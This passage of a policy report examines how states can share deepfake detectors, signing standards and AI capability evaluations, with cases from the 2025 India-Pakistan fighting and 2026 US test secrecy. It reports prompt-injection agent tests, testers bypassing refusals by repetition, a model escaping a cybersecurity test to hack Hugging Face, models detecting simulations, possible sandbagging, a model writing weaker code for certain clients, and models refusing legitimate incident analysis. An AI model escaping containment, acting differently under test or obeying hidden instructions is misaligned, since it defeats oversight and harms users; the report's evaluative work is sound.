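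Training data matters more. Chandra and colleagues retrained the free detectors on 60% of their material and tested them on the rest. AASIST's AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 after training on about 34 hours of recordings. The best retrained video detector reached 75% accuracy, close to the 78% of the best commercial one, which suggests that the companies' main advantage is their data. These results probably overstate the gains, because the training and test clips came from the same year and the researchers had used commercial detectors to help label some of the audio. A detector retrained on fakes from 2024 would also need newer examples by now.

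A small state can supply the genuine recordings itself, because its broadcasters and parliament have years of them, with its leaders speaking local languages. Confirmed fakes are scarcer, but a donor state that collects them from many countries could share its collection and add to it regularly.

The recipient also needs people who can interpret the results. The best field evidence for this comes from WITNESS, a human rights organization that trains people to document abuses on video. In 2023 it launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes suspicious material from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers to forensic experts. The people who submit material presumably send what they could not settle themselves, and a crisis team would face similarly hard cases.

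Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, describe what went wrong in that year's cases:

- A video appeared to show the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture at peace talks with Ukraine. Its resolution was too low for a conclusive result.
- A clip of an Israeli strike on a street in Tehran was a recording of a monitor playing security camera footage, so many of the traces a detector needs were gone.
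- Many detectors analyze only faces, which made them ineffective on video of the bombing of Tehran's Evin prison.
- Recordings in Khmer, Libyan Arabic and Bolivian Spanish gave less reliable results because the detectors' training data lacked them.
- In Georgia, a tool flagged a video in a court case against protesters as AI-made. Experts found that it had reacted to ordinary editing, including blurred areas and a red circle that pointed to a detail.

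The experts solved some cases that software could not. When a recording surfaced in which the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure apparently discussed his influence over the media, one team made an AI copy of his voice and compared it with the recording. A native Spanish linguist helped confirm that a supposed recording of former president Evo Morales was genuine. In other cases the experts did not know the language, so they had to rely on the tool's score and had no way to notice a mistake.

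Earlier cases had already led WITNESS to write a checklist for people who build or buy detectors. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) covers whether a tool performs under real conditions, whether its results can be explained, and whether people outside rich countries can get and use it. A detector can have an excellent laboratory score and fail on all three points. According to its *News and Events* page, WITNESS has also adapted its rapid response force for individual regions, starting with Brazil's October 2026 elections.

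A small state may benefit more from joining such a network than from getting the software. Experts are expensive, and one country may need them urgently only a few days a year, so several countries could share a team. Each would still need a few people of its own who know the local dialects and politicians. This need for local staff makes detectors harder to share than a signing standard.

### The India-Pakistan fighting of May 2025

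Fakes spread between India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed states, during their fighting in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Kashmir on April 22, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India launched missile strikes on May 7, Pakistan struck back, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire on May 10.

In a video that appeared on May 8, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the chief spokesman of Pakistan's military, seemed to admit that the military had lost two JF-17 fighter jets. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, found that several Indian news outlets, including the *Times of India*, reported the admission as fact and later deleted or rewrote their stories. ISD's *Missiles and misinformation* (2025) reports that one copy on X had 824,800 views by May 14 and that X never attached a Community Note, a correction written by users.

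Some people caught the fake quickly. The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*, a fact check from a Pakistani newspaper, quotes an X post from the same day that called the video apparently altered. Chatterjee's *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, a full debunking, appeared on the Indian site BOOM at 1:15 p.m. on May 9. A reverse image search had traced the footage to a press conference on December 27, 2024, with the same journalists in the same room. The digital forensics expert Hany Farid confirmed that the voice was AI-made and did not match the mouth movements.

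Detectors gave mixed results. One tool that Alt News used rated the sound 99% likely to be AI-made but the pictures only 3%. The pictures scored low because most of each frame was real, but a government that screened only the pictures would have let the video through. NewsMeter's *Pakistan’s General admits to losing two JF-17 fighter jets?* reports that five of seven audio detectors on another platform flagged the clip. The old press conference was much stronger evidence than any of these scores.

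Most of the false material did not need AI. *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War* (Khan, Raj and Khan, 2025) found that recycled footage was the most common technique on both sides. People presented footage of bombings in Gaza as Indian strikes, and footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia as the destruction of Karachi's port. A Pakistani government account posted a montage that included a clip from the video game Arma III. But one of the most popular fakes, an image of a cricket stadium in Rawalpindi in ruins, was made with AI and had 9.6 million views. Only 73 of the 437 misleading X posts examined had a Community Note.

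ISD traced how the Karachi story grew. Posts on X claimed that India had destroyed the port, and at least ten Indian news channels reported an attack. On May 9 the port's own account posted that an Indian strike had caused heavy damage. The port later blamed the post on hackers. A detector could not have exposed the post, because it was a plain written statement from the port's real account. If the port normally signed its statements, the missing signature would have been a useful warning.

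False material reached senior politicians. Kiren Rijiju, an Indian cabinet minister, shared a report that used a picture of a 2023 naval exercise as evidence of the attack on Karachi. In the Senate on May 15, five days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's deputy prime minister, Ishaq Dar, cited a fake *Daily Telegraph* front page that called his country's air force the "undisputed king of the skies." Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* reports that the newspaper confirmed it had never published the page.

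There is no public evidence that any of these fakes changed a military decision, but governments rarely publish what their commanders believed during a battle. The most popular fakes were easy for the government concerned to check. Pakistan's leaders could ask their own officials whether Karachi's port was burning or their jets were missing. A fake about the enemy's intentions, such as a recording of an order to prepare a nuclear strike, would be much harder to check, but none of the well-known fakes of May 2025 was of that kind.

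BOOM's debunking took about a day in a conflict that lasted about four days. That is fast for journalism and could help prevent gradual escalation into a wider war, but a leader with only minutes to respond to a supposed launch could not wait that long.

### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake in 2026

The opposite error, dismissing a real image as fake, occurred during the 2026 war in Iran. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes the aftermath of American strikes that hit an elementary school in Minab on February 28. Iranian authorities put the death toll at around 170, most of them children. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, and some opposition accounts immediately called it AI-made. Later checks found that it was authentic.

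A government can make the same mistake with a detector. If software wrongly flags real footage of an attack, officials may dismiss a genuine warning or accuse the victims of lying, and an enemy can cite the result as proof. Wojciak and anlen found that it takes more work to show that a clip is authentic than to show that it is fake. One obvious AI mistake can be enough to show that a clip is fake, but a clip may still be fake even if analysts find no mistakes in it.

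Fakes also kept circulating. In September, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) debunked a video that had been online since at least March. Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’ includes fake and old* (2026) found that a popular compilation mixed AI-made scenes with real footage from Lebanon and Gaza. Countries can cheaply solve the problem of repeated fakes together by keeping a common library of clips that fact-checkers have already exposed. Software could match new copies against the library, which is usually easier than detecting the same fake again.

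None of this public evidence shows that a fake influenced a commander's decision in 2026, either. The closest case is the American operation against the Chinese cargo ship, but the false claim in that case came from the military's own chatbot.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a fairly accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose a government screens 10,000 clips during a crisis, of which 100 are fake. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips will raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900), so only about 15% of its alarms will be correct. With a weaker detector that catches 70% of fakes and wrongly flags 15% of genuine clips, about 4.5% of alarms will be correct.

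The last three rows of this table use the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured at each detector's normal setting.

| Detector | Fakes caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% caught, 5% false alarms | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 70% caught, 15% false alarms | 70 | 1,485 | 4.5% |
| D3 | 74 | 4,346 | 1.7% |
| Skyra-RL | 28 | 248 | 10% |
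| WaveRep | 12 | 50 | 19% |

WaveRep's alarms are the most reliable in the table, but only because it flags so few clips, and it misses 88 of the 100 fakes. D3 catches far more fakes but also flags 44% of genuine clips. A minister told only that a detector "catches 74% of fakes" would not know how unreliable its alarms are.

For a small state, the main burden is staff time. If an analyst needs half an hour to check an alarm, 585 alarms take about 293 hours, or 37 eight-hour shifts. A team of ten could just finish them in a four-day crisis. The 1,555 alarms from the 70% detector would take 97 shifts. In four days, the team would check about 40% of them and find perhaps 29 of the 100 fakes, while spending nearly all its time on genuine videos.

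The same detectors are much more useful on clips that people already have good reason to doubt. If half the clips are fake, about 95% of the 90% detector's alarms are correct, compared with about 82% for the 70% detector. This is one reason fact-checkers get more out of these tools than a government would by screening everything online. A crisis team should run its detector on the few clips that could affect a decision, starting with those that already look odd.

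A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose 100 of 10,000 clips are fake, and two independent detectors each catch 90% of fakes and wrongly flag 5% of genuine clips. Both will flag 81 of the fakes and about 25 of the genuine clips, so 77% of the clips they both flag will be fake. In practice, heavy compression may confuse both detectors. A reverse image search or a phone call to the supposed speaker is a better second check because it does not depend on the quality of the file.

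A clip that the detector doesn't flag may still be fake. The 90% detector lowers that chance from 1% to about 0.1%, which is useful. WaveRep lowers it only to about 0.9%, so the officials learn almost nothing when a clip passes. They should not tell a leader that a video "passed" without explaining how often fakes pass.

So a detector's alarm should only prompt further checks. While analysts look for an original, officers can compare the clip with radar, satellite images and reports from the place it supposedly shows, and diplomats can ask the other government about it over a channel with signed messages. If a video shows missiles leaving a base but no sensor has picked up a launch, that mismatch is a better reason to wait than any detector's score. If the sensors do show a launch, officers should not dismiss that evidence just because a detector flags the video as fake.

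## Sharing tests of dangerous AI capabilities

Evaluations are harder to share than signing standards or detectors because a complete evaluation includes software, questions, access to the model and experienced testers. But a state can share some of these parts and keep the others.

### Why states without AI companies need tests

Even a country with no AI industry faces the risks of powerful models, because anyone with suitable computers can download and run open-weight ones. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were open-weight models built in China.

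In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing laboratory, published its first estimate of how well open-weight models can hack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI measured a gap of six to ten months.

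The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones suited to someone like a data analyst to ones suited to a security expert with at least ten years' experience. The seven-month figure comes from "The Last Ones," a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released nearly seven months earlier. Nobody defends the simulated network, so the test probably overstates what these models could do to a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

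The lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026, AISI found that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. At a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models with similar abilities would have appeared between August and November, though AISI warns that its results cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

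A small state that uses an unmodified model is better off reading AISI's results than running its own tests, since the model has the same abilities in every country and the results are free to read. The state needs its own tests when people there change the model, use it in a language nobody else has tested, or connect it to other software. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which can turn a chatbot into an agent that acts on its own. AISI reports that testing institutes in several countries agree they should evaluate the whole system, including the model and the software around it, but have not settled how.

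### The parts of an evaluation

Test software sends tasks to a model, records what the model does and scores the results. AISI released its program, Inspect, for free in 2024. An Inspect test has a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a scoring rule. Singapore's Moonshot is also free and open, and comes with ready-made question sets. Neither program reveals anything sensitive, so a state that shares one loses nothing when a rival downloads it.

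Public question sets are just as cheap but become less reliable over time, because developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the questions. Suppose a model can work out the answers to half of a public set and has memorized the answers to 30% of it. It will score about 65% (the 30% it has memorized plus half of the remaining 70%), so testers will overestimate its capabilities. A developer could also make a dangerous model look harmless by training it to fail or refuse the known questions.

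Governments therefore want questions that no model has seen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing center. Experts chose the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and Scale keeps them private. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically got half the questions right, while the best got about two-thirds. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as having a possible harmful use.

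Writing such a set is expensive. If experts spent five hours on each question at $100 an hour, 600 questions would cost $300,000. Sharing it is also risky because one leak could spoil the test for everyone who uses it. Detailed biological, chemical or nuclear questions might also give a weapon maker useful hints, and export rules may cover some of them.

Elicitation means getting the strongest performance out of a model, for example by giving it better instructions, more computing time, useful tools or extra attempts. Extra attempts alone can change the result. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each try, a tester who lets it try once will usually record a failure, but over five independent tries it has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once. A real attacker can keep trying, so the higher figure is a better guide to the danger.

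Refusals can mislead an inexperienced tester in the same way. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Critics of sharing worry most about elicitation, because a method that gets a model to hack better may also get it to write better software.

Computing costs less than it might seem to. AISI estimates that one long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models, and about $85 with Anthropic's closed models. AISI ran each model ten times, which would cost about $460 with GLM-5.2 or $12 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Access to a closed model requires the developer's consent, and sometimes its government's. Even full access does not guarantee useful results, as Brookings notes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

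The skill to interpret results takes the longest to build. Even AISI could not always tell why a model stalled partway through a simulated attack. The model might have lacked the hacking skill for the next step, or it might have lost track of a long plan. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because better planning software might soon fix the second problem. A specialist laboratory is also expensive to run. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the American testing center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

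| Part | Main cost | What a recipient can do with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | Almost nothing to copy | Run and score tests if it finds questions elsewhere |
| Public questions | Almost nothing to copy | Try them on an open-weight model by hand |
| Restricted questions | Experts' time and secure storage | Check what a model knows, but probably not the most it can do |
| Elicitation methods | Skilled staff and some computing | Get better work out of any model, for any purpose |
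| Access to the model | Computers for an open-weight model, permission for a closed one | Explore it informally |
| Skill in interpretation | Years of salaries and practice | Judge the results that other laboratories publish |

The last row suggests training people before sending anything restricted. A few specialists who can read AISI's reports critically would immediately help a small government and could later tell it which tests it needs.

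### What the joint tests found

AI testing institutes from several countries have practiced running the same tests together. Their network, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to AISI (2026). In December 2025 the UK government announced a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and became the network's coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety" and reflects a focus on the science of measurement.

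The first joint exercise, held between October and November 2024, was a rehearsal to find out how hard it was to run the same test in three countries. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public question sets. According to NIST, the US standards institute, members knew that some of the questions were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones. Their experts met every week to compare notes.

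The next exercise, described in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, from English and French to Telugu and Swahili. Singapore used Moonshot to run the tests, and the other institutes helped translate more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Native speakers then judged the answers. The models' safeguards were usually weaker in other languages than in English, by up to about 10 to 15%.

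Only a speaker of the language would notice some of the most useful findings. In Malay, Telugu, Swahili and some other languages, a model might begin with a warning and then give part of the harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid blunt refusals, which would seem impolite. A foreign tester could mistake a polite refusal for agreement, or an opening warning for a refusal.

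A third exercise, which the network reported in July 2025, tested AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user openly asked for help with fraud. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused the fraud requests and completed the harmless tasks without obeying the hidden instruction.

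The larger, closed model passed about 46% of the time on average and the smaller, open-weight one about 23%. The closed model did better in English than in other languages, but the open-weight one did not. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so chance could explain many of the smaller gaps between languages.

Low scores did not always mean unsafe behavior. Agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English, sometimes because of faulty tools or translations. An agent can also avoid causing harm through incompetence. If it fails to leak a password because it cannot use the email tool, it may leak one once its developer improves the agent.

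Seah and colleagues also had two AI models grade the agents and compared their verdicts with those of human judges. The AI graders and the humans disagreed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the language and the grader. They disagreed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The AI graders were usually more lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Some passed agents that had started on a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, while human judges failed them for starting. In Mandarin, though, both AI graders were stricter than the humans.

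People also sometimes disagreed with one another, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. They settled some of these cases by discussion. A recipient that got only the finished questions would miss those discussions.

Lenient grading could badly mislead a state that has few testers of its own. Suppose human judges would pass 40 of 100 agent runs, but an AI grader passes 20 runs that they would fail and fails 5 that they would pass. The AI grader would then report a pass rate of 55%, and officials would think the agent is much safer than it is. The recipient would do better to have people grade a random sample of runs in the local language and use the results to correct the AI's figure.

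The cooperation in these exercises is encouraging. Kenya helped design and judge the agent tests, contributing ten fraud tasks, and Singapore handled most of the technical work for everyone. The exercises are much less informative about catastrophic risks, since most of the questions tested whether a model would refuse or behave carelessly. Anyone with an open-weight model can often train the refusals out of it, so a government worried about pathogens needs to know what the model can do without them. The agent exercise had a separate strand on hacking, which AISI led. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names the EU's AI Office as one of three members that ran that strand's tests.

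### China and other states outside the network

Six of the nine nuclear-armed states (China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia) are outside the network. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American or Middle Eastern country belongs. The United States is a member but is not among the participants in the language and agent exercises. NIST (2026) promised in February that the American center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

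Outsiders can still download Inspect, Moonshot and the questions from the language exercise, but they miss the meetings where testers argue about borderline cases and learn from each other's mistakes.

China has no single body like AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, links existing institutions and represents them abroad. These institutions include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry that runs safety tests on Chinese models. In 2025 the Shanghai laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models that covered hacking, biological and chemical knowledge, and deception. China could therefore contribute tests to a joint exercise as well as receive them. In the network's language exercise, Singapore and Australia ran the Mandarin tests.

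China's absence matters more than most countries' because its companies make many of the best open-weight models. If the maker of GLM-5.2 finds a dangerous ability and removes it before release, every country where people use the model benefits. Testers in Nairobi who find it after release can warn Kenya, but they cannot change the copies already in use elsewhere. So for open-weight models, sharing a good test with a Chinese developer may help most, even though China is far from the least capable state.

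Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, would go further than sharing tests. He wants the United States to develop methods for removing dangerous abilities from open-weight models, along with safeguards that users cannot easily strip out, and to share both with China, as it shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. If the methods worked, other countries would have less need to test every model. Developers would still need to test whether the removal had worked, and some might refuse to make their models less capable.

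### Why the United States made some tests secret

In 2026 the United States began to move its most sensitive tests into classified channels. President Trump's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a secret benchmark for AI hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American ones, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models." Developers may voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement.

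Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that officials finished the rules for companies in August, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems. The benchmark and the thresholds were classified, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was unclassified, but the White House would not publish it, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that an NSA official who wanted access to "all" models also would not name the participating companies.

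The order does not explain the secrecy, but there are sensible reasons for it. Secrecy keeps the questions out of training data. Publishing a hard hacking test might reveal which software flaws the NSA knows about, and a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it.

Secrecy also hides mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearances review the tests, which would bring in outside experts without making the questions public. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises another worry, that hackers may target the sensitive model details that federal agencies collect.

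The secrecy extended beyond the NSA. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had been publishing reviews of AI models, and in May it signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On June 30, the office of Republican Senator Ted Budd announced that he had asked for the reports to resume, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

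The pause had at least one exception, an assessment of GLM-5.2 that the center published in July and that Hedlin links to. But ABC News reported in November that the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader.

The change has affected even close allies. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a September *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI their new models until American officials had tested them. A senior official defended this as normal policy for American companies. The models were already on public sale, so AISI could still test the public versions, but it lost the chance to warn the developers about problems before release, and perhaps access to versions with fewer safeguards.

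A weaker state can expect less than the UK gets. It can use the free software, the public questions and whatever AISI publishes. NIST also opened an evaluation platform in July, but *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes the platform's test data as exclusive. No outside laboratory can check a model against the NSA's threshold without the questions or the passing score.

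Washington could give partners much of the benefit without sharing the test itself, by telling them when a particular open-weight model has crossed the threshold so they know to patch their systems. After enough of these warnings, rivals might learn roughly where the threshold lies, but they would not see the questions. The order lets agencies share assessments with AI developers and researchers, and does not mention foreign governments.

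### Keeping a model inside the test

A hacking test gives a model tools and asks it to break into computers. If the test network has a route to the internet, the model may attack computers outside the test. The hack of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 began this way, when an experimental OpenAI model got out of a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed another of the year's AI hacking incidents, which CBS News described in a headline as the fourth of its kind. OpenAI has far more money and expertise than most government laboratories, so it would be unwise to assume that a new laboratory in a poorer country could contain a similar test.

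Small risks add up because testers repeat their tests often. Suppose a laboratory puts 20 models through five simulated networks ten times each, for a total of 1,000 runs. If each run has a one in 10,000 chance of reaching an outside system, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. At a less careful laboratory, where the chance is one in 1,000 per run, it is about 63%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that escapes are independent, which they would not be if one badly configured machine caused several. Still, the example shows why a setup that had no escapes in ten trial runs may be unsafe.

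The institutes in the agent exercise avoided this danger with fake tools. When an agent "sent" money or an email, the program returned a plausible reply and nothing left the machine. But in English, the closed model appeared to recognize the simulation at least twice and the open-weight model at least five times. One agent made up personal data for a fake application for an American Social Security number, then advised the user to run such "simulations" responsibly. A model that behaves differently when it identifies a test as fake will give misleading results.

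Open-weight models are easier to contain during testing than closed ones, because a laboratory can run them on its own computers with no outside connection, while testing a closed model usually requires a link to the developer's servers. The testing framework Inspect can confine a model's commands to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but the laboratory's staff still have to set up the sandbox correctly and notice when it fails.

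A state sharing its tests could therefore begin with written questions, which need no tools, and then add tests of agents that use fake tools. It should send a realistic hacking test only after its own specialists have tried and failed to break out of the recipient's laboratory. Until then, it could run the hacking tests at home for the recipient and send back the results.

The recipient also needs a plan in case a model escapes during testing. Hall reports that when Hugging Face investigated its break-in, commercial American models refused to analyze some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model. Before a laboratory starts testing, it should have a model ready that will analyze such code.

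The plan should also cover warning other governments. If a model under test in Pakistan broke into an Indian power company, India could easily mistake it for a deliberate attack unless Pakistan quickly explained it in a signed message.

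## Limiting misuse through the form of access

A government that shares a safety tool can describe the idea, give away the software, run the tool itself and send back answers, or limit access to a few approved users. Attackers could misuse almost any safety tool, but a well-chosen form of access can prevent much of that misuse while keeping most of the protection.

### Four risks of working with a rival

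Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, name four ways in which joint work on AI safety could hurt a country that takes part:

- It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, because some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful.
- It could advance the rival's capabilities in particular and so shrink the country's lead.
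- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate what AI hackers could do to a power grid, for example, researchers need to know where the grid is weak.
- It could give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as a chance to hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

They then rate four areas of work against each risk. Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents. Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used. Infrastructure covers shared software and computers.

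| Area | Dangerous capabilities generally | Rival's capabilities | Exposed secrets | Openings for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

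Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on protocols and verification than on the other two areas, though they don't advise against cooperating on those. The ratings are their own judgments, and they did not set out to weigh the benefits of cooperation.

The ranking is sensible on average, but the areas are too broad to use for deciding whether to share a particular tool. Verification includes signing formats, which are safe to publish, and watermark decoders, which are not. Infrastructure has the worst ratings, but it includes harmless testing software such as Inspect as well as shared computing clusters, which a rival could use to train a dangerous model. Bucknall and colleagues point out several of these differences.

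The minimal rating for the risk of sabotage through protocols looks too low. In 2006 NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had promoted. A year later, two Microsoft cryptographers showed that whoever chose the method's constants could have kept a secret number for predicting its output, which would let anyone who had that number work out secret keys made with the method. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had done this, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. A written standard can therefore contain a backdoor, and rivals who agree on a signing format should ask where every constant in it came from.

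A rating of "moderate" also doesn't show how much damage a leak would do. With hypothetical figures, a 1% chance of losing $1 billion has five times the expected loss of a 20% chance of losing $10 million. A few questions about nuclear weapons could therefore pose more risk than everything else in a joint testing program.

### Turning safety tools to harmful ends

A forger who has a copy of a detector can calculate which pixels to change to fool it, rather than relying on trial and error. Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid tried this in 2020 on an image detector with an AUC of 0.95 (guessing scores 0.5). They changed at most the last binary digit of each pixel's color values, a difference too small to see. The AUC fell to 0.0005, which means the detector rated almost every fake as more genuine than almost every real photograph.

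Keeping the detector secret would have given only limited protection. Carlini and Farid also attacked it without access to it, by developing the attack on a substitute detector, and reduced its AUC to 0.22. A state that withholds a detector therefore makes forgery harder but does not stop skilled forgers, and it leaves the intended recipient without a detector.

Elicitation can increase a model's capabilities as well as measure them. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems, and a model's score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. Developers can build such techniques into their products, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some have done so with this one.

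Even without elicitation methods, a test of dangerous abilities lets a developer who wants those abilities measure progress. In a similar case from drug research, a small American company had software that scored molecules for toxicity so that its chemists could avoid the poisonous ones. In an experiment published in 2022, its researchers reversed the scoring to reward toxicity. In under six hours the software proposed 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents, though the researchers made none of them.

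A hazard list can help an attacker who simply reads it. A would-be poisoner who sees a DNA company's list of sequences it must not sell can learn what to look for and, from the gaps, what the company will not notice. A list of unrepaired software flaws poses the same problem.

Provenance records can endanger the people who make them. A signed protest video may carry the time, the place and a certificate tied to one phone, and police could use these to find whoever filmed it. Many color printers create a similar risk by adding faint yellow dots that encode the printer's serial number and the date. In 2017 security researchers read the dots on a secret NSA document that a news site had published, although investigators had already identified the leaker, Reality Winner, from records of who had printed it.

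Signatures that identify people pose little danger when two governments sign their own crisis messages, because the signers are officials acting in public roles. The danger becomes serious if a state sharing the tools helps a repressive government require signatures on everything its citizens post. A safer system would let a news organization sign on behalf of its sources and leave out their names and locations.

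A shared tool can also harm its recipient. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) describes a test of Qwen3-Coder, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the stated client was an American defense contractor. If 20% of its programs were hackable otherwise, about 24% would be hackable for that client. Alibaba may not have intended this, since models pick up odd behaviors from their training data. But a government that used a foreign model to write its signing software could not easily tell whether a flaw was accidental or deliberate.

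### When a safety tool leads to more risk

Even an honest recipient may become less careful. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. Engineers had expected seat belts, padded dashboards and other required equipment to save many lives. Peltzman's estimates suggested that drivers had responded by taking more risks, and that more pedestrian deaths had offset the lives saved inside the cars.

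Later evidence was more favorable to seat belts. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that wearing them reduced deaths, though by less than the US government had assumed, and found no significant sign that belted drivers were more careless. Analysts should therefore check for risk compensation in each case rather than assume that it cancels the benefit of a safety measure.

Suppose a government uses an AI system for ten risky tasks a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious accident. It can expect 0.01 accidents a year. A new safety test then halves the risk per task, and the reassured government raises the number of tasks to 30. The expected number of accidents is now 30 × 0.0005, or 0.015 a year, which is 50% higher than before the test. With 20 tasks, it would have stayed at 0.01.

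If a tool removes a share r of the risk per use, total risk falls only if use grows by a factor of less than 1/(1 − r). That factor is 10 for a tool that removes 90% of the risk, but only about 1.1 for one that removes 10%. A weak tool that officials think is strong is the most likely to increase total risk, which is a good reason to share error rates along with any detector.

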